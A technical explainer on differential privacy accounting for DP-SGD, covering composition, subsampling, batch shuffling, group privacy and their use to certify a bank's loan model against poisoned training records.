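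The general remedy is a dominating pair, two distributions that are at least as easy to tell apart as any of the mechanism's output distributions on neighbouring datasets. Zhu and colleagues require this to hold at every ε, including negative values. One can then convert the exact divergences between these two known distributions with no loss beyond numerical error.

The dominating pair doesn't have to come from real datasets, which is useful because no single pair of datasets may be the worst at every ε. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a mechanism that releases an exact answer only if a noisy check suggests that no single record could change it. For some neighbouring datasets, the only leak is through the noisy check, and the privacy loss stays below a fixed limit. For others, the check passes by mistake with probability δ, and the answer then reveals which dataset the mechanism used.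 The first case is worse at small ε and the second at large ε, and a dominating pair covers both.

They prove that every mechanism has a tight dominating pair, meaning one whose privacy profile equals the mechanism's own. One can build the pair from that profile as two distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, however complicated the mechanism's output is. The tight pair for the bank's mechanism with two tables has Rényi divergences larger than α/2, because the pair has to match the Gaussian leak at some values of ε and the randomised-response leak at others.

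Zhu and colleagues store the privacy loss L of a pair as its characteristic function, the average of e^(isL) for every real number s. This is the Rényi formula at complex orders. It stays finite however heavy the tails of the loss are, whereas the divergences at orders above 1 can be infinite. Zhu and colleagues account separately for the probability of an infinite loss.

The remedy depends on access to the mechanism. A bank that trains its own model knows the noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps, which are enough to write down a dominating pair for DP-SGD. A bank that buys a model with only a published RDP profile can't do this, even if the seller used Gaussian noise.

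## Adding up privacy loss over many training steps

A dominating pair describes one training step, but DP-SGD usually takes between 1,000 and 300,000 steps, according to *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, 2021). Every step releases a noisy gradient computed from the same loan records, and an observer could combine all of these gradients. Composition means working out the total privacy loss of several releases.

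If each of 100 training steps uses every record and adds Gaussian noise with μ = 0.1, someone who sees all 100 outputs can average them, which shrinks the noise tenfold and leaves the record's effect unchanged. No other use of the outputs reveals more about the record, so the whole run is exactly as private as one Gaussian release with μ = √100 × 0.1 = 1. This is the mechanism from the earlier sections, and its ε is 4.38 at δ = 0.00001. Any accounting method should give an ε close to this.

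### Adding up pairs

If each of k steps is (ε, δ)-DP, the whole run is (kε, kδ)-DP. This rule, basic composition, holds even if each step depends on the results of earlier ones. In the example, the total δ of 10⁻⁵ is split evenly over 100 steps, so each gets 10⁻⁷. One step has ε = 0.447 at that δ, so basic composition gives ε = 44.7 for the run, ten times the true value.

Basic composition allows for the worst possible loss at every step. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) shows that when Laplace noise protects each release, this happens only if all the noise values fall on the same side. With 100 releases, the probability of that is less than one in 10³⁰.

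Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan used this fact to prove a better rule, advanced composition. If a step satisfies pure differential privacy, its loss lies between −ε and ε, but its average is at most ε²/2. Over k steps the averages add up to at most kε²/2, while the random parts partly cancel and grow only like √k. In Steinke's version, the run has a total δ of kδ + δ′ and a total ε of

kε²/2 + ε·√(2k·log(1/δ′))

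For 100 steps of pure differential privacy with ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, this gives 5.8, compared with 10 from basic composition.

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, found the best possible rule for combining k steps with the same (ε, δ) pair. Their worst case is k copies of a mechanism that reveals the dataset with probability δ and otherwise runs randomised response with log-odds ε. This is the worst case because any (ε, δ)-DP mechanism, on any two neighbouring datasets, is a post-processed version of this one. If ℓ of the k reports are false and no step reveals the dataset, the total loss is (k − 2ℓ)·ε. The number of false reports follows a binomial distribution, so one can calculate the total δ exactly.

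The next table applies each method to the 100 Gaussian steps. For the rules that add (ε, δ) pairs, it uses roughly the best split of δ between the steps and the final bound.

| Method | Total ε at δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|
| Basic composition | 44.7 |
| Advanced composition, Steinke's version | 33 |
| Best possible rule for pairs | 28.5 |
| Rényi bounds, added and then converted | 4.73 |
| Full curve | 4.38 |

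The original formula for advanced composition has a larger first term, kε·(e^ε − 1), and gives a total ε of 49 here, which is worse than basic composition. Murtagh and Vadhan (2015), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, found that the best possible rule usually lowers the total ε by 30–40% compared with the original formula.

Even the best possible rule for adding (ε, δ) pairs gives more than six times the true ε, because it must also hold for randomised response, whose privacy loss is about 0.447 in size at every step. The loss of a Gaussian step with μ = 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.1 and exceeds 0.447 only about once in 200,000 steps. Over 100 steps, the total loss has a standard deviation of about 4.5 for randomised response and 1 for the Gaussian. Reducing each step to a pair discards this difference, so no rule for adding pairs can recover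 it.

The total privacy loss is harder to compute when the steps have different (ε, δ) pairs. Murtagh and Vadhan extended the best possible rule to this case, but their formula sums over every subset of the steps. They proved that computing the exact answer is #P-complete even when every δ is zero, which makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the answer to any chosen accuracy, and built it into a tool that helps researchers divide a privacy budget among the statistics they want to publish.

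### Rényi bounds simply add

The total privacy loss of a run is the sum of the losses at each step, because the probability of a sequence of independent outputs is a product and the loss is a logarithm. The Rényi divergence of order α depends on the average of e^((α−1)·L). For independent steps, the average of a product is the product of the averages, so after taking logarithms,

ε_α(run) = ε_α(step 1) + ε_α(step 2) + … + ε_α(step T)

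Each step of DP-SGD depends on earlier steps, because its gradient is computed from the parameters they produced. Steinke's proof for zCDP shows that for any fixed earlier outputs, the next step's average of e^((α−1)·L) stays under the same limit. Adding the step therefore multiplies the average for all steps so far by at most that limit, so the privacy bounds still add.

In the example, each step has a Rényi bound of 0.005α. Over 100 steps these add up to 0.5α, which is exactly the Rényi profile of one Gaussian release with μ = 1, so adding them doesn't loosen the bound. The bound loosens only when the trainer converts the total to an (ε, δ) pair, which happens once, at the end, instead of 100 times.

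Abadi and colleagues introduced this approach for DP-SGD and called it the moments accountant. They computed the logarithm of the average of e^(λL) for a range of λ, added it up over the steps, and used Markov's inequality at the end. With λ = α − 1, this is the same calculation as Rényi accounting. They showed that the noise multiplier needed for a given (ε, δ) grows like q·√(T·log(1/δ))/ε, where q is the sampling rate and T is the number of steps. With advanced composition, the required noise multiplier has an extra factor of √(log(T/δ)).

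Rényi accounting also takes little computing time, and Gopi and colleagues point out that this time doesn't depend on the number of steps. But it gives only an upper bound on ε, and more computing time doesn't bring that bound closer to the true value.

### Adding the losses themselves

The alternative is to keep the whole distribution of the privacy loss. Suppose the bank publishes two answers through randomised response, each correct 73.1% of the time. An answer has a loss of +1 if correct and −1 if false. The total loss is +2 with probability 53.4%, 0 with probability 39.3% and −2 with probability 7.2%. At ε = 1, only a total loss of +2 contributes to δ, and it contributes 1 − e^(1−2) ≈ 0.63 of its probability, so δ ≈ 0.34.

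Finding the distribution of a sum in this way is called convolution. Repeating it thousands of times for a continuous loss would be slow, so software puts the loss on a grid and uses the fast Fourier transform, which turns convolution into multiplication. For T identical steps, the software transforms the distribution once, raises each value to the power T and transforms back. *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (2019) introduced the method, and *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (2021) extended it to steps that differ, such as when the noise changes partway through training.

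The main difficulty is that rounding errors can add up. On a grid with spacing 0.001, rounding every loss up could add as much as 10 to the total over 10,000 steps. Gopi and colleagues adjust the rounded distribution so that its average matches the true average. Rounding errors from different steps then tend to cancel, and the total error is closer to √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. This allows a much coarser grid, so the running time for T identical steps grows like √T, compared with T^1.5 for the best earlier method. Their program also returns lower and upper limits on the true ε, so the user can see how large the error might be.

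*Connect the Dots* (2022) improves the rounding itself. A privacy profile is a convex curve when plotted against e^ε. The method calculates the profile exactly at the grid points and joins these points with straight lines. The lines never fall below the curve, so the result is a valid guarantee, and the paper proves that no other valid estimate on the same grid is better. It also gives a method for producing underestimates, which are useful for checking the error, and proves that no single underestimate is best.

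Another option, the saddle-point accountant, avoids convolution. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) describes how it reweights the privacy loss distribution exponentially, much as a Rényi divergence does, and then approximates the reweighted sum with a normal distribution.

Dong and colleagues' trade-off functions also compose exactly, but their theory has no general method for calculating the result, whereas the privacy profile provides one. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses the profile to add DP-SGD's privacy loss to the privacy loss from noise on the test input. This gives a certificate against an attacker who alters both the training data and the loan application.

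### Random batches

So far, each step has used every record. In DP-SGD, a record enters each batch only with probability q, and the accounting has to include the reduction in privacy loss from the steps that leave it out.

Measure the noisy sum of gradients in units of the clipping threshold C, along the direction of one record's gradient. Without the record, this number comes from N(0, σ²). With it, the number comes from N(1, σ²) if the record is in the batch and from N(0, σ²) if it isn't, which makes a mixture:

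(1 − q)·N(0, σ²) + q·N(1, σ²)

Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, prove that the Rényi divergence between these two one-dimensional distributions bounds the divergence for the whole gradient vector. They suppose that the observer knows which other records are in the batch, which can only make the observer's task easier. The two possible outputs then differ only along the record's own gradient, so the other directions can be ignored. They also show that a gradient shorter than C never gives a larger divergence than one of length C, because adding noise to the longer case makes it equivalent to the shorter one.

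For the divergence of the mixture from the plain normal distribution, whole-number orders have an exact formula:

ε_α = log( sum over j from 0 to α of (α choose j)·(1 − q)^(α−j)·q^j·e^(j(j−1)/(2σ²)) ) / (α − 1)

The formula comes from expanding the αth power of the density ratio. Mironov and colleagues proved that the divergence in the opposite direction is never larger, so the formula covers both added and removed records.

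In Abadi and colleagues' example, σ = 4, q = 1% and training runs for 10,000 steps. At order 2, the formula gives 0.0000064 per step, compared with 0.0625 for a step that uses every record. Sampling therefore makes the divergence about 10,000 times smaller, a factor of roughly q². At very high orders this reduction mostly disappears, because the divergence then depends almost entirely on the rare outputs that indicate that the record was in the batch.

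Mironov and colleagues also proved a simpler bound, ε_α ≤ 2αq²/σ², which holds when q is below 1/5, σ is at least 4 and the order α isn't too high. At order 2 it is about four times the exact value. In Abadi and colleagues' example, the bound holds only up to about order 14, while the best order for the final conversion is between 17 and 20, so the exact calculation is better.

The mixture and the plain normal distribution also form a dominating pair for the step. In one order, the pair covers removing a record, and in the other order, adding one. Software can convolve the losses for each case separately and use the larger δ.

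One can also summarize the step's privacy guarantee as an (ε, δ) pair and then apply a general rule for how random batches improve that pair. *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (Schuchardt, Stoian et al., 2024) shows that even the best such rule is tight only in the worst case over all mechanisms with that pair, so it can be loose for a particular mechanism.

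### How far the methods differ

The next table gives the results for Abadi and colleagues' example. The first two values are theirs, and the others follow from the mixture above.

| Method | ε at δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|
| Advanced composition of pairs | 9.34 |
| Moments accountant with Markov's inequality | 1.26 |
| The same Rényi bounds with the sharper conversion | 1.04 |
| Full curve | 0.95 |

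Switching from (ε, δ) pairs to Rényi bounds gives most of the improvement. Most of the remaining gap between 1.26 and 0.95 comes from the conversion rule. With the sharper rule, Rényi accounting gives a bound about 9% above the one from the full curve. The whole run is almost as private as a single Gaussian release with μ ≈ 0.25.

The gap can be larger when there is less noise. Gopi and colleagues tested a run with σ = 0.8, q = 0.1% and δ = 10⁻⁷. Rényi accounting significantly overestimated ε, while their own upper and lower limits were nearly equal. An approximation that treats the total loss as exactly normal significantly underestimated ε, which is the more dangerous error. In this run, a record enters only one batch in a thousand, but it can leak a lot when it does. A normal distribution with the same spread assigns too little probability to such large losses.

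Gopi and colleagues estimate that if tighter accounting lowers the calculated ε from 2 to 1, it can allow four times as many passes through the data for the same privacy budget.

### Where Rényi bounds are still easier to use

The full curve is harder to use when the trainer decides how much noise to add during training. The composition theorems above apply when each step depends on earlier outputs, but only if each step's privacy parameters are fixed in advance.

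Suppose the bank publishes one answer through randomised response (t = 1), then uses that answer to choose between a second randomised response and a Gaussian release with μ = 1. To find the total δ at ε = 1, we compare the second releases at ε = 0 if the first loss was +1, and at ε = 2 if it was −1. At ε = 0, randomised response is worse for privacy, with a δ of 0.462 against the Gaussian's 0.383. At ε = 2, the Gaussian is worse, with a δ of 0.021 against zero. A bank that happened to make the worse choice each time would have a total δ of 0.343. If it had settled on the second release in advance, the total would have been 0.338 with randomised response or 0.286 with the Gaussian, so neither of those totals is a valid bound when the choice depends on the first answer.

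Both options satisfy the Rényi bound α/2, so the total is at most α whichever the bank chooses. If the bank knows all its options in advance, it can get a valid curve by using the larger δ at every ε. If the choice of noise is open-ended, the bank can use Rényi accounting, which only requires keeping a running total at each order and stopping before the total passes its limit. If every step is exactly Gaussian, a running total of μ² works too, because the curves of two Gaussian mechanisms never cross.

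Rényi bounds are also useful when the bank trains many models with different settings and keeps the best one. Adding up the privacy loss of every run would give a large total. If the bank instead draws the number of runs at random from a suitable distribution, the Rényi bound for the model it keeps is a few times that of a single run, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the expected number of runs. Newer analyses also do this with privacy profiles, but the Rényi version is simple to apply.

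### Batches in the proof and batches in the code

The mixture above applies to Poisson sampling, the independent draws in the DP-SGD recipe. Most training code instead shuffles the data and cuts it into equal batches, as Abadi and colleagues did. Poisson sampling is awkward for large datasets because it fetches records from random places in storage and its batches vary in size. Ertan and van Dijk (2026) note in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* that most practical implementations shuffle but still report privacy parameters as if they had used Poisson sampling.

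The choice between shuffling and Poisson sampling affects privacy because a shuffled record appears exactly once in every epoch, or pass through the data. Under Poisson sampling with the same average batch size, the record misses the whole epoch about 37% of the time. If there were almost no noise, an observer would detect the record in every shuffled epoch but in only about 63% of the Poisson ones. Shuffled batches also depend on each other, so the privacy losses at each step can't be added as if they were independent. Earlier numerical work discussed by Ertan and van Dijk found weaker guarantees for shuffling than for Poisson sampling.

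Ertan and van Dijk prove a limit on how little noise can protect a record in one shuffled epoch with M batches. Their test looks at the largest of the M noisy outputs, measured along the record's gradient. The record shifts one output by 1/σ in units of the noise, while the largest of M purely random outputs is around √(2·log M). If the shift is larger than that, the test can detect the record. So either σ is at least 1/√(2·log M), or an observer can do much better than guess whether the record was used. With 1,000 batches, the threshold is σ ≈ 0.27. Below it, some test has false-positive and false-negative rates both under 28%.

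This threshold shows that shuffling can't hide a record when there is very little noise, however many batches there are. It is well below the noise multipliers of 0.8 and 4 in the examples above, so it doesn't show that typical runs fail. Ertan and van Dijk found that even noise at the threshold noticeably reduced accuracy, and they proved that Poisson sampling has the same limit up to a constant factor.

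A bank that has already trained on shuffled batches can use a safe bound that ignores the shuffling. If neighbouring datasets differ only in that one record is blanked out, the other records keep their places and that record affects one batch per epoch. Each epoch is then at least as private as a Gaussian release with μ = 1/σ. Abadi and colleagues' 10,000 steps make up 100 epochs with σ = 4, so the bound over all epochs is μ = √100/4 = 2.5, ten times the 0.25 from Poisson accounting.

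Newer sampling schemes are designed to combine convenient batches with strong guarantees. Balls-and-Bins sampling puts each record in one randomly chosen batch per epoch, independently of the others. Random allocation puts each record in a fixed number of randomly chosen batches. Ertan and van Dijk report that these schemes come close to the privacy of Poisson sampling and have efficient numerical accounting, although Ertan and van Dijk's one-epoch limit still applies when each record appears once. Sampling batches of a fixed size also needs its own proof. Mironov and colleagues list an earlier Rényi bound for that scheme, which is 6αq²/σ² instead of 2αq²/σ² and covers replacing a record instead of adding or removing one.

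### What the code divides by

The code can also depart from the proof after it adds the noise. The accounting covers the noisy sum of gradients, but training divides this sum by a batch size. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that the division can leak information if the divisor depends on the data.

Suppose the code divides by the expected batch size, N·q, where N is the number of records. Adding one record changes N to N + 1, which makes the noise in the update slightly smaller. The change is tiny in any one coordinate, but an observer can combine the evidence from all of the model's coordinates. By a rough calculation, with 50,000 records and a million parameters, one step leaks as much as a Gaussian release with μ ≈ 0.028. Over 10,000 steps, this grows to μ ≈ 2.8, compared with about 0.25 for Abadi and colleagues' run without the leak.

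Wang and colleagues also found that the guarantee weakens as the number of parameters grows. In one of their examples, an observer who misses half of the true cases has a false-positive rate below 20%, though under the usual analysis it should be above 40%. They tested four published training methods, three of which use Opacus, Meta's library for private training. All four leaked more than the usual analysis allows. The tests used small datasets, where changing one record matters more, because larger ones would have taken too much computation. However, they argue that the guarantee can also be significantly weaker for large datasets.

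Fixing the sampling rate and the divisor before training, and keeping them the same if the dataset changes, removes the leak. Dividing by a constant is post-processing and adds no privacy loss. The leak also disappears if a blank record replaces the real one, because N stays the same. For the bank, though, an attacker can change N by inserting records, so a certificate based on the usual accounting may be wrong if the divisor depends on N.

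### An observer who sees every step

Composition also covers the case of an observer who sees the model after every step. The bank uses only the final model, so its true privacy loss may be smaller than the bound. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes theoretical work that proves better guarantees in some settings where the intermediate models stay secret.

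There may be little room in general to prove a smaller upper limit on ε. Researchers audit private training by planting an unusual record, training many models with and without it, and measuring how well a test can tell the two groups apart. This gives a lower limit on the true ε. Modi and colleagues report that such audits of DP-SGD have come within about 30% of the proved upper limit, including some in which the auditor saw only the final model.

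Their own method filters out suspicious records during training. It brings the audited ε close to zero in many tests but does not change the proved ε. A certificate has to use the proved value, because an audit measures only the attacks that somebody has tried.

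## When several training records change

The guarantees so far compare datasets that differ in one record, but an attacker who can alter one row of the bank's loan table can probably alter several. Group privacy covers datasets that differ in several records. Mironov motivates it with the example of a family whose members have a lot in common and answer a survey together. The bank's certificate needs the function K for r changes, which group privacy provides.

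The general rules all work by changing one record at a time. Changing one record in dataset D gives D₁, changing another gives D₂, and so on until k changes give D_k. Each dataset is a neighbour of the next, so the one-record guarantee applies to every consecutive pair. The rules differ in how much tightness they lose when they combine these guarantees.

### Chaining (ε, δ) guarantees

Let p₀, p₁, …, p_k be the probabilities of some set of models under D, D₁, …, D_k. The guarantee gives p₀ ≤ e^ε·p₁ + δ and p₁ ≤ e^ε·p₂ + δ. Substituting each inequality into the one before it gives

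p₀ ≤ e^(kε)·p_k + δ·(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

The sum is a geometric series, so for groups of k records the mechanism satisfies approximate DP with parameters

( kε, δ·(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) )

Schuchardt and colleagues quote a simpler and looser version, which multiplies δ by k·e^(kε).

The δ for k changed records grows exponentially with k. Abadi and colleagues' example run has ε ≈ 0.95 at δ = 0.00001. The rule gives δ = 0.56 for 12 changed records and a δ above 1 for 13, which guarantees nothing. According to Bun and Steinke, the guarantee breaks down at roughly log(1/δ)/ε records, which is 12.1 here.

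Anyone who knows the whole privacy profile can get a much better group bound by starting from a different pair, but a bank that has only one published pair can't do this. For example, a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1/16 has ε = 0.204 at δ = 0.00001, and for 16 records the rule turns this pair into (3.27, 0.0011). Starting instead from ε = 0.286 and δ = 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ gives the group ε = 4.58 at δ = 0.00001, close to the exact value of 4.38.

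### The general Rényi rule

Rényi divergences don't obey the triangle inequality, but they obey a weaker version. For any distributions P, R and Q, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

D_(α/2)(P‖Q) ≤ (α − 1)/(α − 2)·D_α(P‖R) + D_(α−1)(R‖Q)

Let R be the output distribution on a dataset that differs in one record from each of two datasets, which differ from each other in two records. Both divergences on the right are then at most ε_α, the one-record bound at order α. When α is at least 4, the right-hand side is at most 2.5·ε_α, which Mironov rounds up to 3·ε_α. Changing two records therefore halves the order and triples the bound. Repeating the argument c times gives his rule that changing 2^c records divides the order by 2^c and multiplies the bound by 3^c. The starting order must be at least 2^(c+1), so that the final order is at least 2.

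This condition is a practical problem for large groups. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* that software typically searches orders from 2 to 100. A group of 64 records needs a starting order of at least 128, so the rule can't handle it unless the software searches higher orders. The rule also covers only powers of two, so a group of 17 has to be treated as a group of 32.

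For the Gaussian mechanism, the rule gives a bound about five times too large for 16 records. The one-record bound at order α is αμ²/2. To bound the effect of 16 records at order α, the rule takes the one-record bound at order 16α, which is 16 times αμ²/2, and multiplies it by 3⁴ = 81, giving 1,296 times αμ²/2. But 16 records can move the mean at most 16 times as far as one record, and the divergence grows with the square of that distance, so the true multiplier is 16² = 256. The rule's bound is therefore too large by a factor of 1,296/256 ≈ 5.06. For k records, the factor is about k^0.58.

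Most of this excess comes from rounding 2.5 up to 3 and from using the same factor at every order. The exact factor is (2α − 3)/(α − 2), which is 2.5 at order 4 and 2.03 at order 32. With the exact factors, changing 16 records multiplies the bound by 22.8 instead of 81 when the final order is 2. As the order grows, the multiplier falls towards 16 and the rule becomes almost exact for the Gaussian mechanism.

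### Rules for zCDP and Gaussian DP

zCDP bounds the divergence at every order, which lets Bun and Steinke choose the orders more cleverly. They use Hölder's inequality to show that

D_α(P‖Q) ≤ kα/(kα − 1)·D_β(P‖R) + D_(kα)(R‖Q), where β = (kα − 1)/(k − 1)

Here R comes from a dataset that differs from P's in k − 1 records and from Q's in one. Suppose the Rényi divergence after k − 1 changes is at most (k − 1)²ρ times the order. The first term is then at most k(k − 1)ρα and the second is at most kρα, so their sum is at most k²ρα. The bound holds for one record by definition, so by induction a ρ-zCDP mechanism satisfies k²ρ-zCDP for groups of k records. The Gaussian mechanism attains this bound at every order.

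Gaussian DP has an even simpler rule. Under μ-GDP, one changed record can raise a probability p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + μ). Each further change adds another μ inside the brackets, so k changes give kμ-GDP. For any trade-off function, applying the one-record bound K once per changed record bounds the combined effect.

The privacy bound weakens much faster with the number of changed records than with the number of training steps. Over T Gaussian steps, μ grows only like √T. But k changed records can all shift the same noisy sum in the same direction, so μ grows in proportion to k. Changing sixteen records instead of one therefore raises μ as much as training for 256 times as many steps.

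The next table compares the rules for 16 records and a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1/16. The group guarantee is exactly 1-GDP. The zCDP and Rényi rows use the sharper conversion at the best order.

| Rule | ε for 16 records at δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|
| General Rényi rule | 12.4 |
| General Rényi rule with the exact factors | 5.01 |
| zCDP | 4.73 |
| (ε, δ) rule from the best starting pair | 4.58 |
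| Gaussian DP | 4.38 |

Strong protection for groups reduces accuracy. Bun and Steinke apply their rule to the whole dataset of n records and find that the output can carry at most n²ρ nats of information about it (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If all n records are copies of one random list of d yes-or-no answers, accurate averages would reveal most of the list, so accuracy requires n to be at least proportional to √(d/ρ). Robustness to poisoning has a similar drawback. Protection that prevents 100 inserted records from changing the decision on a loan applicant also prevents 100 honest new records from changing it.

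### Convert to Gaussian DP before applying the group rule

Suppose the bank knows only that its mechanism satisfies ρ-zCDP and wants a Gaussian DP guarantee for k records. It can apply the group rule for zCDP and then convert k²ρ, or convert ρ first and then multiply μ by k. Chen and colleagues prove that converting first gives a stronger guarantee for two or more records.

The proof uses their optimal conversion μ(ρ) from zCDP to Gaussian DP. They show that the ratio μ(ρ)/√ρ rises steadily as ρ grows. The ratio at k²ρ is therefore larger than the ratio at ρ. Multiplying both by k√ρ gives

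k·μ(ρ) ≤ μ(k²ρ)

With ρ = 1/512 and 16 changed records, converting first gives μ = 1.25 and converting last gives μ = 1.28. With 64 changed records, converting first gives μ = 5.0 and converting last gives μ = 6.8. A Gaussian mechanism with this ρ would have μ = 4 for 64 records. Converting last can make μ up to 60% larger than converting first.

Converting last ignores that the records change one at a time. The worst mechanism with parameter k²ρ is randomised response, which moves from one distribution to a very different one in a single step. No chain of k steps that each satisfy ρ-zCDP can connect those distributions. Converting first keeps the limit on each step.

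It is also best to convert each step's ρ to Gaussian DP before composing the training steps. But for mechanisms whose privacy loss stays within an interval of fixed width, such as the exponential mechanism, Chen and colleagues prove that the group rule should be applied before the conversion.

### Changed records rarely share a batch

The general rules don't account for random batch sampling because they use only the one-record guarantee, which doesn't specify that the changed records enter the batch independently. With a sampling rate of 1%, a batch contains none of 16 changed records about 85% of the time, exactly one about 14% of the time, and all 16 with probability 10⁻³².

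Liu and colleagues therefore proposed a rule specifically for DP-SGD. Their Theorem 8 takes the one-record Rényi bound and replaces the sampling rate q with

1 − (1 − q)^r

which is the probability that a batch contains at least one of the r changed records. The noise multiplier σ stays the same.

The rule is wrong because it accounts for how often a changed record enters the batch but not how many enter together. The one-record bound assumes that the sum of clipped gradients moves by at most C, the clipping threshold. If five changed records are in the batch and their gradients all point the same way, the sum can move by 5C. When every batch contains the whole dataset, q = 1 and the formula gives 1 for any r, so the bound for 16 changed records is the same as for one, although their divergence can be 256 times as large.

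*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* corrects this error by also dividing σ by r. The corrected rule treats every batch with at least one changed record as if it contained all r. The resulting bound is valid because r records can move the sum by at most rC, but it is usually far too pessimistic.

### A closed formula for the group

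Jiang and colleagues keep track of how many changed records are in the batch. If k of them are, the Gaussian divergence at order α is at most αk²/(2σ²). For a group of m records, they average over the binomial distribution of k:

ε_α = log( sum over k from 0 to m of (m choose k)·(1 − q)^(m−k)·q^k·e^(α(α−1)k²/(2σ²)) ) / (α − 1)

The formula doesn't require rounding to a power of two or reduce the order. It provably improves on the general Rényi rule by a factor of about m^0.58 if σ grows in proportion to m and a batch contains more than one changed record on average. In several of the paper's experiments, including neural network training, it reduced the noise needed by more than a factor of ten.

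But the formula can be loose when changed records rarely enter a batch. It equals the divergence for an observer who sees the noisy gradient and also learns how many changed records were in the batch. A real observer doesn't learn this number, which accounts for much of the protection that random batches provide. For a single changed record at order 2, the formula is about 1/q times the exact value.

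The next table gives each rule's Rényi bound at order 2 for one training step and 16 changed records. The first column uses the settings of the CIFAR-10 experiments in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, which draw batches of 128 from 50,000 images. The second column is a made-up example that samples records much more often and adds more noise. The general rule starts from the exact one-record divergence at order 32. The last row is the exact divergence when the attacker removes 16 records whose gradients all point the same way.

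| Rule | q = 0.256%, σ = 3 | q = 10%, σ = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| General Rényi rule | 0.0010 | 0.051 |
| General Rényi rule with the exact factors | 0.00028 | 0.014 |
| Liu and colleagues, Theorem 8 (invalid) | 0.00019 | 0.0026 |
| Theorem 8 with σ divided by r | 22 | 0.76 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 0.0051 | 0.016 |
| Exact, 16 removed records | 0.00020 | 0.010 |

Theorem 8 gives a value below the exact one in both columns, so it can't be a valid bound. In the first column it is only 4% too low, because two or more of the 16 records share a batch in fewer than one step in a thousand. In the second column it is about a quarter of the exact value. The error also grows with the number of changed records, reaching 25% at 100 records with the first column's settings.

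Jiang and colleagues' formula is about three times better than the general rule in the second column, where a batch contains 1.6 changed records on average. In the first column, where the average is 0.04, it is five times worse than the general rule. They prove that the formula is optimal to within a gap proportional to the average number of changed records per batch. The true divergence at order 2 is roughly proportional to the square of that average, so when the average is small, the gap can be much larger than the divergence.

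### The tight pair for additions and removals

Both specialised Rényi proofs for inserted or deleted records assume that one dataset contains the other. That assumption fails if an attacker deletes eight loan records and inserts eight new ones. Jiang and colleagues give a separate proof for altered records, but it doesn't cover every mixture.

Schuchardt and colleagues derived a dominating pair that covers any combination of r₊ additions and r₋ removals. In units of the clipping threshold, the pair for one step is

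P = sum over i from 0 to r₋ of (r₋ choose i)·q^i·(1 − q)^(r₋−i)·N(i, σ²)

Q = sum over j from 0 to r₊ of (r₊ choose j)·q^j·(1 − q)^(r₊−j)·N(−j, σ²)

P describes the noisy sum on the original data and Q the noisy sum on the altered data. Here i is the number of removed records that would have entered the batch, and j is the number of added records that enter it. In the worst case, the gradients of the removed records all point one way and those of the added records all point the opposite way. The unchanged records contribute equally to both sums, so they cancel. With one removal and no additions, the pair P and Q reduces to the mixture from the previous section.

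The proof sorts the possible batches into events and pairs batches across the two datasets so that paired batches differ as little as possible. It then replaces the real batches with the worst-case ones that differ by the same amounts. If the proof sorts so finely that it compares individual batches, the bound can be looser than earlier results, because it no longer benefits from uncertainty about which batch the trainer drew.

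The pair of distributions is tight for DP-SGD when nothing is known about the network or its gradients. Software can convolve the pair's privacy loss distribution over the steps of the run, as it does when one record changes.

### Why each split needs its own certificate

The bank doesn't know how an attacker would divide R changes between additions and removals. There are R + 1 possible splits, each with its own profile. Taking the largest δ at each ε combines these into one profile, which gives a valid but looser certificate, as it does for a single added or removed record.

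*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* illustrates the loss with 100 changes, q = 0.256% and σ = 0.05. With so little noise, one changed record stands out by 20 standard deviations, so an observer can almost always tell when a batch contains one. That happens in 22.6% of batches if all 100 records are in the same dataset. For a single training step, the effect on a rival class with share p of the vote is easy to calculate:

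- If the attacker adds 100 records, the share can rise to 0.226 + 0.774p.
- If the attacker removes 100 records, it can rise to p/0.774.
- If the attacker adds 50 and removes 50, it can rise to p + 0.120.

In a two-class vote, the prediction is safe if the rival class starts with less than 35.4% of the vote for additions, 38.7% for removals, and 38.0% for an even split of additions and removals. A guarantee that covers every split has to use the lowest limit, 35.4%.

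Under the combined profile, the share can rise to p + 0.226, which lowers the limit to 27.4%. This is the same bound as for an attacker who adds 100 records and removes 100, twice as many changes as the bank meant to allow. The combined profile is too pessimistic because it takes its values from additions at some ε and from removals at others, while a real attacker has to choose one split between the two.

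The bank only has to check splits between removals and additions that add up to exactly R. Smaller attacks are covered because a changed record may have a gradient of zero. The work grows in proportion to R, since each split needs its own profile. If the attacker can only alter existing records, the bank needs to check only one split, with r removals and r additions for r alterations.

When σ/q is large, the splits are hard to tell apart. The means of P and Q differ by (r₊ + r₋)·q, which depends only on the total number of changes, and both distributions have a spread close to σ. The whole run then behaves almost like one Gaussian release with

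μ ≈ R·q·√T/σ

For the CIFAR-10 settings above, eight passes through the data take 3,125 steps, and 16 changed records give μ ≈ 0.76. That corresponds to a divergence of 0.58 at order 2, while the exact total for 16 removed records is 0.62. The approximation gives a rough idea of how many changes a training run can withstand, but it can understate the privacy loss, so a certificate should use the tight pair.

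## One prediction certified under each accounting

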